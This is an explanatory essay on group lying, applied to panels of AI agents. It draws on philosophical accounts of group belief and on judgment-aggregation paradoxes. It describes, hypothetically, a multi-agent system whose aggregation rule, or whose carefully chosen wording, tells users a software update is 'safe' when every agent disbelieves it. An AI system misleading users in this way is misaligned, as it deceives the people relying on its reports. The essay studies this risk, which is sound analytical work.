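# Can a group of sincere AI agents tell a lie?

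## What does it take for a group to lie?

A group lies when it states something it believes to be false. The standard examples come from companies and governments, such as the tobacco firms that told customers for decades that smoking was harmless. The philosophical work on defining group lies dates mostly from 2018 onwards and deals with human groups. But companies now also give work to teams of AI agents that jointly produce a single answer, and it is not obvious whether the definitions fit those teams.

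Suppose three AI agents review a software update before release. Each honestly answers every question it receives. An ordinary program combines their answers by a fixed rule, and the customer receives a one-line message that the update is safe. But if someone then asks each agent whether the update is safe, all three say no. The program has no bug, and nobody tampered with it. The next section explains how the agents' votes lead to this result. Whether the message is a lie depends first on what lying is.

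### From one speaker to a group

Philosophers largely agree on what it takes for a single speaker to lie. The speaker must assert something they believe is false (Marsili 2023, *Group Assertions and Group Lies*). Many philosophers add that the speaker must intend to deceive the listener about it. The doctor in an example from *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (Hormio 2022) meets all three conditions when telling a patient that cigarettes have no bad effects on health, knowing that they cause cancer.

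On the widely accepted view, as Benton describes it in *Lying, Belief, and Knowledge*, a lie can happen to be true. A man who thinks the brakes on his car are worn out but swears to a buyer that they are fine has lied, even if a mechanic later finds nothing wrong with them. So even if the three reviewers were all mistaken about the update and the customer's line was true, the question of lying would still be open.

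Marsili starts with a definition of group lying that replaces "the speaker" with "the group" in the individual definition. Jennifer Lackey's definition in her book *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) has nearly the same three clauses. Hormio quotes Lackey's definition and builds on it.

| | One speaker | A group (Marsili's starting point) | A group (Lackey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The speaker asserts a claim | The group asserts a claim | The group states a claim to someone |
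| Belief | The speaker believes it is false | The group believes it is false | The group believes it is false |
| Intent | On many views, the speaker intends to deceive the listener about it | The group intends to deceive the audience about it | The group intends to be deceptive about whether it is true |

The last row omits a disagreement between Lackey and Marsili about intent. Lackey's term "being deceptive" covers attempts to conceal information as well as attempts to plant a false belief. Marsili instead drops the intent clause. This disagreement, which a later section discusses, matters a great deal for AI systems because it is hard to say whose intention it would be.

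Marsili also loosens the belief clause, which is the more immediately useful change for AI agents. He imagines the US National Security Council before the invasion of Iraq, with members who think it unlikely that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction but cannot rule it out. They hide the contrary evidence and issue a memorandum stating that Iraq has such weapons. This looks like a lie, even though no member outright believes the statement is false. If it is one, a group can lie when it is merely more confident that its statement is false than that it is true. Language models can give their verdicts as probabilities, so the looser clause will often suit them better. If three reviewers each put the chance of "safe" at 30 per cent, a system that told the customer "safe" on their behalf would be in much the same position as the council.

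A group can also make a statement with no regard for the facts. Lackey calls this group bullshit, and Hormio explains that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, needs no conviction either way. A company bullshits in this sense if it declares its product harmless without ever having checked. An AI system might do the same if it produces a confident sentence on a matter about which none of its agents has formed a view. The opening case is different because the reviewers looked into the matter and reached a view.

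### How a group says something

Groups assert things in two ways. In a joint assertion (Marsili calls it "collective"), the members coordinate to say something together, as when two scientists write an article or demonstrators shout a slogan in unison. In a proxy assertion, an authorized spokesperson says something on the group's behalf. Most official statements by companies and governments are proxy assertions.

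A spokesperson does not have to share the group's view or even belong to the group. A company's outside lawyer, for example, can commit the company to a claim with one sentence. Boyd concludes in *Would We Lie To You?*, a review of Lackey's book, that a group can therefore assert something that none of its members has asserted or believes. The spokesperson's authority does not have to be legitimate either. Marsili agrees with Lackey that the spokesperson needs authority in fact, whether it was gained through agreement, inheritance or force.

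Marsili and Lackey disagree about what the spokesperson has to do. Lackey requires only that the spokesperson reasonably intend to convey the claim. Marsili objects that people often convey things without asserting them, and gives the example of an invented company, Nicotella, which knows that the battery in its new e-cigarette can explode. It advertises only that the smoke is safe, which is true, and leaves customers to conclude that the device is safe. On Lackey's account of assertion, Nicotella has asserted that the device is safe, and so has lied. Marsili thinks it has misled people without lying.

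Marsili's alternative requires the spokesperson to state the claim explicitly, present it as true, and commit the group to it. This commitment means the group owes reasons if someone challenges the claim and stands to suffer (in reputation, for instance) if the claim turns out to be false.

The requirement of explicitness matters for AI systems because whether a system asserts something can depend on the wording of its final line. "The update is safe" asserts safety, but "All three checks returned a majority of passes" does not, even if every customer who reads it installs the update without hesitation. A system that uses the second wording might badly mislead its users without telling them anything its agents reject.

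### A group made of AI agents

An AI agent here means a large language model (a program trained to produce text) that works on a task under its own instructions, often with tools such as a web browser. A multi-agent system puts several agents on the same job and gives the user one result. The agents may be copies of the same model that differ only in their instructions. Something has to turn their outputs into one result, and this can be a few lines of ordinary code or another agent.

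Marsili borrows a distinction from the sociologist Erving Goffman between the animator, who physically produces the words, the author, who chooses them, and the principal, who answers for them. A press secretary who reads out a prepared text is only the animator, while one who improvises is also the author. In both cases, the principal is the group they speak for. In the software example, the combining program that puts the result on the customer's screen is the animator, the developer who wrote the template "the update is safe" is arguably the author, and the principal, if there is one among the agents, is the panel of reviewers taken together.

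From here on, we assume that the final output of a multi-agent system is a proxy assertion on behalf of the group of agents. The operator has set up one channel for the system's answers, and users treat what comes through it as the system's word, so its role is roughly that of an official spokesperson.

People can reasonably object to this assumption. A combining program has no awareness of speaking for anyone. The system's commitment to its claims is also weak. It can often give reasons when a user asks for them, but the company that runs it bears most of the sanctions for a false claim. We could treat the company as the speaker instead, but then its managers' beliefs would matter, and they may never have heard of this update. That would also leave unanswered whether the agents can lie as a group.

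A panel of agents also may not be the kind of group that can lie. Hormio limits her account to groups whose institutional structure lets them form beliefs of their own, such as corporations, governments and universities. Three agents with set roles and a fixed rule for reaching a verdict have very little of this structure. Someone who thinks it is too little will conclude that the panel cannot lie as a group.

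### Sincere agents and accurate agents

A sincere agent reports as true only what it takes to be true, as far as its answers under neutral questioning show. Neutral questioning means asking the agent about the same matter outside the task, with no role to play and no hint of what answer anyone wants. The definition relies on this questioning because nobody can simply look up what a language model believes. How far such questioning can be trusted is a problem for later.

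An agent is sincere if it says what it believes, even if the belief is false. A reviewer that overlooks a security hole and reports that there is none is sincere but wrong. If it thinks it has found a hole and still reports none, it is insincere, even if the hole turns out to be imaginary. Hormio treats groups the same way, counting a group's statement as honest if the group actually believes it, whether or not it is correct. So a high score on an accuracy test is poor evidence that an agent is sincere, and finding that a system made a false statement isn't enough to show that it lied.

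The definition also allows a sincere agent to withhold what it thinks, as long as it doesn't report anything it rejects. If the system never asks a reviewer whether the update is safe overall, the reviewer can believe it is unsafe, never say so, and still be sincere. How much can go wrong as a result depends on how the system collects and combines its agents' reports.

Three arrangements cover much of what people build.

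The simplest procedure is to vote on answers. Each agent considers the whole question and gives its own answer, and a program returns the most common one. For the software update, each reviewer would read the code and vote "safe" or "unsafe". Writers on group judgement call this a conclusion-based procedure because the members vote only on the conclusion.

In a premise-based procedure, the developer decides in advance what makes the update safe, perhaps that it leaks no data, does not damage old files and does not open the machine to attackers. The agents vote on each of these points but not on safety itself, and the program reports "safe" if every point wins a majority. An advantage of this procedure is that the developer can see the reasons for each verdict, including which points failed.

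In a pipeline, the agents work in sequence rather than voting. Each uses the output of the one before, and the last writes the answer. One agent might read the code and take notes, a second might condense the notes, and a third might write the message to the customer from the condensed version, without having seen any of the code.

The customer cannot tell these apart. All three can end in the same sentence on the same screen.

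### Why honest members are not enough

The natural way to check a group for lying is to check each member, but this works only if a system of sincere agents is always sincere itself. Engineers would like this to be true, since testing agents one at a time is much easier than testing everything they might do together.

The philosophical literature gives little support for inferring that a group is honest because its members are. *Knowledge Lies and Group Lies* (Staffel 2018) holds that group lies are "not straightforwardly related" to lies told by individual members. This leaves room for some complicated relation between the two, but it is enough to rule out the simple inference.

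Hormio describes an organisation in which some members sincerely believe a claim and others sincerely reject it. The spokesperson belongs to one camp, while the organisation's experts belong to the other. The spokesperson says what he believes and need not intend to deceive anyone, but Hormio argues that the statement can still be a lie by the group. The discussion is based on a real case at the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose administrator announced in 2019 that climate change was not a top environmental crisis. He was speaking for the agency, so the claim was the agency's, and it went against years of reports by the agency's own scientists.

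If Hormio is right, the EPA example is already a group lie with a sincere speaker, who believed what he said. It does not settle the software case, because none of the reviewers there believes the line that reaches the customer.

Companies have also tried to separate a group's responsibility from that of its members. Ball's *Critical Notice*, another discussion of Lackey's book, recounts two corporate scandals that Lackey opens with. After cheating on emissions tests, Volkswagen argued that certain individuals were to blame and the company was not. In a 1984 case, National Semiconductor accepted that the company was responsible but would not blame any individual. Lackey finds both positions inadequate and wants the group's responsibility to depend in some way on what its members did. If the members are sincere agents that each did their job, it is hard to see which of their actions the group's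 responsibility could depend on.

Different parts of a group can also satisfy different clauses of the definition. Boyd raises this problem against Lackey, who offers no theory of group intention: spokespersons, decision-makers and ordinary members may each account for a different part of what the group believes, does and intends, and untangling them may be difficult. In the software example, the combining program produces the statement, the reviewers disbelieve it, and no part of the group appears to intend to deceive.

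A group may not disbelieve a claim even when all its members do. On one influential theory, which Oxford University Press's *Group belief* lays out and then attacks, a group believes whatever its members have openly agreed to let stand as its view, whatever they privately think. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, accepts the awkward result that a tobacco company is making an epistemic mistake, not lying, when its directors all know that smoking kills but jointly adopt the position that it does not. If that is right, three agents that each think a piece of software is unsafe, but jointly adopt the position that it is safe, are not lying as a group either.

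## How can a group reach a verdict that all its members reject?

A group can reach a verdict that all its members reject by using the premise-based procedure, in which members vote on the reasons for a verdict but not on the verdict itself. Legal scholars noticed a milder version of this problem in courts, where the outcome can go against most, but not all, of the judges. With one more reason to vote on, the outcome can go against every member.

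### Three judges and one defendant

A court with several judges can use either the premise-based or the conclusion-based procedure, and the two usually agree. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) discuss the cases in which the two procedures disagree, a problem they had earlier named the doctrinal paradox. The name refers to legal doctrine, which specifies which issues settle a case.

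*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives an example with three judges. The law makes a defendant liable for an injury if and only if the defendant's negligence caused it and the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. The judges disagree about both points.

| | Did negligence cause the harm? | Was there a duty of care? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
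| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A court that uses the conclusion-based procedure counts the votes in the last column and finds the defendant not liable, two votes to one. A court that uses the premise-based procedure counts the votes in the other two columns, finds a two-to-one majority for each premise, and holds the defendant liable. The judges' opinions are the same in both cases, and each judge has applied the law correctly to the facts as he or she sees them.

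The two majorities contain different people. Judges A and C think negligence caused the harm, while B and C think there was a duty of care. Only C thinks both, and one vote out of three isn't enough to find liability.

The paradox also arises when any one of several reasons would be enough. In another of Pettit's examples, an appellant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced a confession. One judge finds only the bad evidence, another finds only the forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three want a retrial, but each complaint fails by two votes to one, so a premise-based court refuses the retrial. A panel of software reviewers would behave the same way if it reported only defects that most reviewers had found. If two of three reviewers each found a different fatal bug and the third found neither, the panel would report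 neither bug.

Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, propose that the judges hold a "metavote" on which method to use, since no one method is always right. The judges would first discuss questions such as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome matters more than the reasons for it. A developer who builds a panel of AI agents will more likely choose the method once, in code, before the agents see any cases.

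In *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, Grandi (2018) credits Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952 with versions of the problem that predate its name. But the work on courts sparked wide interest, according to Slavkovik (2016) in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*. Judgement aggregation is the study of how to combine people's yes-or-no answers to logically connected questions.

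### Three employees and a pay rise

Pettit argues that the same conflict can arise outside the law, in any group that settles one question by answering others. He calls this general form the discursive dilemma. His main example is an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the protection would work, and they can bear the loss of pay.

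| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee rejects exactly one of the three premises, and no two reject the same one. If the chair holds a vote on each premise and derives the decision from the results, every premise passes by two votes to one, and the group decides to give up the pay rise. Yet all three employees would vote against giving it up if the chair asked them directly.

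The three AI reviewers who passed the software update are in the same position if the first objects only that it leaks data, the second worries only about old files, and the third worries only about attackers. Each point wins two votes out of three, so the program reports "safe" even though no reviewer thinks the update is safe. All nine votes were honest. The program added up the columns of the table without checking the rows, and every reviewer's row contains an objection.

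Lackey's example of a tobacco company's board follows the same pattern, and it bears on the later question of what such a group believes.

The example assumes that the employees all accept the rule linking the premises to the conclusion. If Employee 1 thought the protection was worth buying for the sake of morale, whether or not it worked, at least one employee would vote for the sacrifice. Similarly, the AI reviewers all reject the update as a whole only if they share the developer's view of what makes an update safe. A reviewer that votes "no" on old files but considers a few damaged files a nuisance rather than a danger may be content with the verdict. So an objection from each reviewer in the voting record isn't enough to show that they all reject the verdict, and someone would also have to ask them about the verdict itself.

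### Why it takes three premises

The judges voted on two premises and the employees on three. With only two premises, majority voting cannot produce a verdict that every member rejects. Each majority contains more than half of the group, so the two must share at least one member. Whoever is in both majorities (Judge C in the liability case) accepts both premises and therefore the conclusion.

Three majorities need not share a member. Employees 1 and 3 think the danger is serious, 2 and 3 think the measure would work, and 1 and 2 think they can bear the loss. Any two of these majorities have an employee in common, but no employee is in all three.

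A group of any size needs at least three premises to reach a verdict that all its members reject. Suppose *n* members vote on *k* premises. If every member rejects the conclusion, every member must reject at least one premise, so there are at least *n* "no" votes in total. But if every premise wins a majority, each premise draws fewer than *n*/2 "no" votes, so the total is less than *kn*/2. Both can be true only if *kn*/2 is greater than *n*, so *k* must be greater than 2.

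Three premises are enough for any group of three or more, except a group of four. In a group of four, a majority takes three votes, so a premise can pass with at most one member against it, and it takes four premises for every member to reject one. A stricter voting rule can also raise the number of premises needed. If a premise needs more than two thirds of the votes, for example, it passes only when fewer than a third of the members reject it, so three premises are too few for every member to reject one.

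With three voters and three premises, there must be at least three "no" votes for every voter to reject the verdict, but each premise can receive only one and still pass. So each voter must reject exactly one premise, and no two voters can reject the same one.

### How often it would happen by chance

That makes the unanimous case seem unlikely, and it is fairly rare under the simplest assumption, which is that each voter is as likely to accept a premise as to reject it, independently of the other voters and the other premises. Three voters can then answer two questions in 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways. Both premises pass and the conclusion fails only if one voter accepts both premises, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. There are six ways to assign these roles, so the chance is 6 in 64, or 9.4 per cent.

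With three voters and three premises, there are 2⁹ = 512 patterns of votes. For the group to reach a verdict that all three voters reject, each must reject a different premise, which can happen in six ways. The chance is 6 in 512, or 1.2 per cent.

These figures cover all 512 patterns, including the many in which a premise fails and the group says no. For a customer who sees a "safe" verdict, only the patterns in which every premise passed are relevant. There are 64 of these, and in 6 of them all three voters reject the conclusion, so about one "safe" verdict in eleven would have no reviewer's support. The following results come from the same count for three voters and other numbers of premises.

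| Number of premises | Chance that all of them pass | Share of those cases in which most voters reject the conclusion | Share in which all three reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 38% | 0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 66% | 9% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 82% | 23% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 91% | 38% |

An update passes a longer checklist less often, but when it does pass, it is more likely that every reviewer objected to something. The table assumes that reviewers judge each part by tossing a coin. Real reviewers who read the same code will tend to agree with each other, and most updates probably have nothing wrong with most of their parts, so the table is useful mainly for showing the direction of this effect.

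List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculates the probability of the two-premise paradox for groups of many sizes. It is 9.38 per cent for three voters, which matches the count of 6 in 64, and 21.6 per cent for 11 voters. For very large groups it approaches 25 per cent, because each premise passes half the time and so both pass a quarter of the time. Only about a quarter of a large random group accepts both premises, so when both pass, a majority is almost certain to reject the conclusion.

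On this model, by contrast, a verdict that every member rejects becomes less likely as the group grows. Each voter has a one in eight chance of accepting all three premises, and one such voter is enough to prevent unanimous rejection. With five voters, the chance that the premises all pass but every voter rejects the verdict is 270 in 32,768, or 0.8 per cent. With 51 voters, the chance that nobody accepts all three premises is only about one in 900, and the chance of a unanimously rejected verdict is lower still, because the premises must also pass.

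List shows, though, that small changes in voters' probabilities can greatly change the model's result. Suppose voters have a 26 per cent chance of accepting both of two premises, a 24 per cent chance of accepting neither, and a 25 per cent chance of accepting each one alone. These chances are close to those of two fair coin tosses, but with 1,501 voters the paradox has a 61 per cent chance of occurring. A different departure from equal chances, of about the same size, lowers that to 17 per cent. In general, the probability of the paradox approaches 100 per cent as the group grows if a typical voter has a more than 50 per cent chance of accepting each premise but a less than 50 per cent chance of accepting both. If any of these chances falls on the other side of 50 per cent, the probability approaches zero.

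With three voters, these small tilts hardly matter, since the chance of the paradox is a little under 10 per cent either way, but bigger ones do. List also considers voters who almost always accept at least one premise, and who are equally likely to accept both, only the first or only the second. The chance of the paradox is then 22 per cent with three voters and 62 per cent with 11.

In the unanimous case, if each of three reviewers raises exactly one objection, picked at random from three points, the objections will all differ in 6 cases out of 27, which is also 22 per cent. So the rate can exceed 1.2 per cent. The rate for a real panel depends on how its members' mistakes and disagreements are distributed, and estimating it for AI agents requires information about their accuracy.

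*Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven, 2014) reports a much lower number. It puts the chance that one agent's beliefs end up contradicting each other below 2 per cent when each agent revises its beliefs by averaging them with those of agents that already think much as it does. These agents do not vote on a shared verdict, so the figure is not an estimate for panels.

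There is little evidence from real votes. List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of three related environmental propositions on the ballot in California in 1990. Voters approved two of them and rejected the third, but fewer than 6 per cent of the voters in the sample had chosen that combination, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected if they had voted at random. This isn't a full discursive dilemma, because no further decision depended on the combination and nobody voted on it as a package. But it shows that even a very large group can adopt a set of policies that few of its members voted for.

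### Why a better voting rule doesn't remove the conflict

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting to other ways of combining judgements. They consider a group of two or more members and a list of claims that includes two separate claims, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. They set six conditions, three on the group's judgements and three on the rule that produces them.

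| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For every claim on the list, the group accepts either the claim or its negation |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a claim and its negation |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts every claim on the list that follows from claims it accepts |
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for every combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are complete, consistent and closed |
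| Anonymity | If members swap views with each other, the result stays the same |
| Systematicity | The result on each claim depends only on how members judge that claim, and in the same way for every claim |

No rule can meet all six. The proof is short and can be shown with three reviewers. Let P be "the update leaks no data" and Q be "the update leaves old files intact". Reviewer 1 accepts both, Reviewer 2 accepts only P, and Reviewer 3 accepts only Q.

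Reviewers 1 and 2 accept P, Reviewers 1 and 3 accept Q, and Reviewers 2 and 3 accept "not both P and Q", so each claim has two supporters out of three. The group's verdict on a claim can't depend on who supports it (anonymity) or on which claim it is (systematicity). So the group must accept either all three claims or none of them.

If the group accepts P, Q and "not both P and Q", then by deductive closure it also accepts "P and Q", which is inconsistent with the third. If it accepts none of the three, it has turned down "not both P and Q", so by completeness it must accept "P and Q". P follows from that, so the group must also accept P, which it has turned down.

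Larger groups with an odd number of members fail in the same way. Adding a pair of members, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, adds one vote for and one vote against each of the three claims, so the majorities stay the same. A group with an even number of members can fail through a tie. If half the members accept "P and Q" and half reject it, the claim and its negation have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

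The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires two thirds of the votes, or all of them. List and Pettit regard universal domain as "scarcely contestable" and find anonymity compelling, but they admit that systematicity is a demanding condition. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity. The employees' votes on danger, effectiveness and cost decide those three questions, but their opinions on the pay rise have no effect. This keeps the group's judgements consistent, but it also means that opposition to the conclusion doesn't count, even when it is unanimous.

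The theorem rules out a perfect procedure, but some imperfect procedures never overrule a unanimous group. A later section compares them.

Grandi's work adds a test for whether majority voting always respects the logical links between claims. The test expresses those links as a set of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these must hold". If no condition has more than two items, majority voting can never break the links, but otherwise it sometimes can. "If the update leaks data, it is unsafe" has two items: either the update doesn't leak data or it is unsafe. "If the update leaks no data and leaves old files intact, it is safe" has three: the update leaks data, it doesn't leave old files intact, or it is safe.

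The reason is again that two majorities must overlap. To break a two-item condition, the group would have to reach two majority verdicts that clash. Some member would have voted for both, which a consistent member doesn't do. Grandi shows that Condorcet's paradox, the best-known puzzle about elections, has the same source. In this paradox, which dates from 1785, a majority prefers the first candidate to the second, another prefers the second to the third, and another prefers the third to the first.

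### Verdicts that pile up over time

A sceptic could reply that most groups never vote on a list of premises. People often agree on what to do without agreeing why, and a committee with no shared list of reasons can't use a premise-based procedure. Slavkovik makes the related point that people tend to talk until they reach some kind of consensus, while a program that counts votes does not.

Pettit accepts that many groups have no shared reasons but thinks they face the dilemma anyway, because their own past decisions become premises. He imagines a political party that decides each question by majority vote as it comes up. In March it promises not to raise taxes, in June it promises to spend more on defence, and in September it has to decide about other spending.

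| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more on other things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | No, spend less |
| Member B | No | No, spend less | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Every member has a budget that adds up. A would cut other things to pay for defence, B would cut defence to pay for other things, and C would raise taxes and spend more on both. But the party's promises in March and June leave no money for other spending, and in September a majority votes for that spending anyway, so the party's budget doesn't add up. Nobody has changed their mind or made a mistake at any of the three meetings.

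The party now has three options. It can keep the September vote and contradict itself. It can follow its earlier promises and turn down the new spending, against the wishes of B and C. Or it can keep the September vote and take back one of the promises. Pettit expects a party that contradicts itself to become a "laughing-stock", and one that always takes back its promises to fare no better. Any group with a purpose needs to convince its members and outsiders that it is pursuing that purpose, so he concludes that it will usually have to abide by its earlier verdicts. In effect, it will follow the premise-based procedure, with those verdicts as the premises.

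In the party's case only a majority objects to the result. But the employees could have voted on the danger in March, the protection in June and the loss of pay in September, and then found in December that these verdicts committed them to a sacrifice none of them wanted. For the reason given above, this takes at least three earlier verdicts if the voters and their opinions stay the same, but one can be enough if the voters change. An operator might replace all the agents on a review panel with a newer model but keep the log of past verdicts for continuity. The new agents could then all reject something that a single old entry commits the system to.

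Pettit describes the general choice as one between responsiveness and rationality. A group can let its members' votes decide every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its verdicts consistent and risk overruling its members. Often the votes will happen to be consistent and the group gets both, but it can't count on that.

The employees could respect their unanimous "no" by taking back their earlier verdict on one of the three premises. But all three passed by two votes to one, so they can't tell from the votes which one to drop.

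Kornhauser and Sager object to how Pettit resolves the dilemma. In paradoxical cases a group cannot follow the majority on both the reasons and the outcome, so anyone who gives priority to the reasons has to justify doing so. They describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, and Jane only about the distance. Patricia prefers the bistro's food, while Lisa and Jane think the ribs are better, but Jane votes for the bistro because it is round the corner. The bistro wins by two votes to one. A premise-based procedure would first establish that most of the friends want to go by the food, then that most of them think the ribs are better, and would send everyone to the rib restaurant. Kornhauser and Sager say it would be bizarre to overrule Jane in this way.

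The restaurant example concerns preferences, and each friend has the final say about her own, whereas a reviewer's judgement that an update is safe can be wrong. So the example doesn't show that a software panel should ignore its reviewers' reasons. But overruling the reviewers still needs a justification, and the one that Kornhauser and Sager find in Pettit's work is about democracy and doesn't transfer well to AI agents. Pettit believes that a group may impose a decision on members whose interests suffer only if it has committed itself to principles that support the decision and has given those members a chance to contest them. The reviewers on a software panel have no such interest at stake, such as a pay rise. Their operator may still want a verdict with reasons attached, because it is easier to check, but that is a weaker ground for overruling all three of them.

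Pettit also uses the dilemma to argue that a group that keeps its verdicts consistent over time, and acts on them, behaves in the ways that lead us to credit a person with beliefs and intentions. He sees no good reason to deny that the group has them too. Its judgements would then be its own, and they could differ from those of every member. On this view, the employee-owned company really judges that the sacrifice is worth making, although nobody who works there agrees.

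## What does a group believe when its members reject its official view?

Pettit thinks the employee-owned company believes what its votes on the premises commit it to. Other philosophers would say it believes what the employees believe, or what they have agreed to treat as the company's view. Which statements can be lies depends on which theory is right, since a group lies only if it believes its statement is false.

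In *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, Broncano-Berrocal traces the main disagreement to whether a group can believe something that none of its members believes. Summative accounts rule this out, and non-summative accounts allow it.

### Counting the members who believe it

On the simplest summative account, as stated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, a group believes a claim if and only if all or most of its members do. This fits much of ordinary speech. In *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, Pettigrew (2022) gives the example of someone who says that in 1916 Russia believed Rasputin was evil. The speaker normally means that most Russians thought so, whatever their reasons and whether or not they had discussed it.

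Asking what most members believe is sometimes too crude. In many organisations only the operative members, those whose role gives them a say in the matter, count towards the group's view, and some may count for more than others. Broncano-Berrocal imagines a group with ten operative members, in which two experts' opinions are worth five points each and the other eight members' are worth one each. If the experts accept a claim and everyone else rejects it, the claim wins by ten points to eight, although 80 per cent of the operative members reject it. He therefore proposes that a group believes a claim if and only if the members who believe it have enough weight between them to determine the group's position. This account would apply to an AI panel that gives a security specialist extra votes.

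Critics object that shared belief isn't enough for group belief. Hormio describes a small stationery manufacturer whose members all think Michaela Coel is one of the most talented young screenwriters. It would be odd to say the company believes this. Critics also object that shared belief isn't necessary for group belief, usually citing committees as examples.

### Agreeing on a view

Pettigrew describes a hiring committee whose three members rank four candidates.

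| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Agnes | Bethany | Caleb | Dragan |
| Member 2 | Agnes | Dragan | Caleb | Bethany |
| Member 3 | Bethany | Dragan | Caleb | Agnes |

After a discussion, the members of a committee agree to present Caleb as the best candidate because he is the only one whom nobody ranked last. None of them believes he is the best. Pettigrew still thinks it is true to say that the committee believes he is. Philosophers call this a divergence case because the group's belief differs from those of its members.

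Lackey rejects this verdict but explains its appeal with a similar example in her piece for Oxford University Press. A philosophy department says that Jane Smith is the most qualified applicant, defends her to the administration and tries hard to recruit her. The most natural explanation of this behaviour is that the department believes what it says.

Margaret Gilbert proposed the joint acceptance account in *Modelling collective belief* (1987) as a better fit for such cases. Under her 1989 conditions, which de Ridder quotes in *Group belief reconceived* (2022), a group believes a claim if and only if its members jointly accept it. They jointly accept it if each has openly expressed a commitment to accept it with the others, on condition that the others do the same, and if this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). A person can accept a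 claim without believing it, by treating it as true when reasoning and acting. In Gilbert's later wording, the members commit to imitating, as far as possible, a single body that believes the claim.

Raimo Tuomela adapted Gilbert's account to organisations in which a few people decide. In his version, only the operative members who decide have to meet its conditions, while the others tacitly accept the result, or at least ought to.

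An early objection to Gilbert's account was that it lets a committee form a belief by holding a meeting, when nobody can believe something just by deciding to. Raul Hakli concluded that Gilbert had described a kind of acceptance and wrongly called it belief. According to Pettigrew, Gilbert has replied that philosophers think belief can't be chosen only because they start from individuals. In *Belief and acceptance as features of groups*, Gilbert adds that the name "collective acceptance" better suits a different phenomenon.

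Lackey also complains that jointly accepted views depend too much on circumstances. A 2021 blog post, also called *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, illustrates this with a group that must predict the winner of a horse race. Most members favour Cisco and a minority favours Whiskey, but the race is about to start, so they settle on Jasper, everyone's second choice. With more time, the majority would have won the others over to Cisco. The post suggests that this probably doesn't count against Gilbert, because individuals also form different beliefs when rushed.

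### Lackey's argument from lies

Lackey's more serious objection uses a slightly fictionalised version of a real case. The directors of Philip Morris know the scientific evidence on smoking, and they all believe that it is highly addictive and harmful. Because of the money at stake, they jointly accept, as the company's official position, that it is neither. The company then prints this in all its advertising. The argument runs as follows:

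1. A group lies only if it states something that it believes to be false.
2. Philip Morris lies when it publishes the denial.
3. So Philip Morris believes that the denial is false.
4. But the directors are the operative members, and they have jointly accepted the denial. On the joint acceptance account, Philip Morris therefore believes it.
5. If so, the company is only saying what it believes, which isn't a lie.
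6. This contradicts step 2, so the joint acceptance account is wrong.

Lackey makes a parallel argument about group bullshit. In her example, BP's managers jointly accept that the chemicals they are spraying on an oil spill are safe, without caring whether this is true. On Gilbert's account, BP believes that the chemicals are safe.

Gilbert's defenders could say that the Philip Morris directors made two commitments, first jointly accepting that smoking is harmful and then agreeing to tell the public otherwise. In that case, the company lied on Gilbert's account too. According to de Ridder, Lackey answers that nothing in the example requires the first commitment. The directors all know that smoking is harmful, but on Gilbert's view a belief that everyone shares isn't yet a group belief. BP's managers couldn't have made a similar first commitment, since they never took a view on the chemicals.

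The philosopher Bill Wringe suggested another defence, based on what the company does, in a discussion at the 2020 Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society. On his proposal, joint acceptance counts as belief only if the group does nothing that makes better sense on the opposite assumption. Philip Morris would fail this test, because it looked for evidence that would confuse the issue and lobbied the medical profession. Lackey replied that really good liars act just as believers do. On Wringe's proposal, a tobacco company that kept up the act perfectly would count as believing its lie.

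### Did the company lie?

Schwengerer keeps the joint acceptance account by rejecting step 2. He argues that people are right to blame Philip Morris, but that they should blame it for holding an improper belief. He gives two ways to understand the company's mistake. If the scientific studies are part of the company's evidence, it has failed to adjust its beliefs to them. But perhaps only the directors have that evidence, and they have jointly accepted that no reliable studies exist. In that case, the company's beliefs fit together, but it lacks evidence that everyone expects a tobacco company to have.

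This explains why the company deserves blame, but it makes Philip Morris sound like a careless researcher, even though the directors adopted the denial to keep selling cigarettes. It also means a company can avoid lying about almost anything by first holding a meeting to adopt what it wants to say. Schwengerer still allows for some group lies, since a group can jointly accept one thing and tell the public another.

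Pettigrew agrees that a company could arrange its procedures so that, in some sense, it believed its own denial, but he doesn't think this would help it escape liability. Suppose you are about to pour a guest a drink when a message appears on your phone, warning that one of the bottles in the fridge contains white spirit. You could open the message to find out which, but you don't, and the guest becomes seriously ill. You are liable even though you didn't know what was in the glass. A company that sets up its procedures so that it never learns of a danger is in the same position. So Philip Morris could be liable even if Schwengerer's verdict is right, although most people would still say that it lied.

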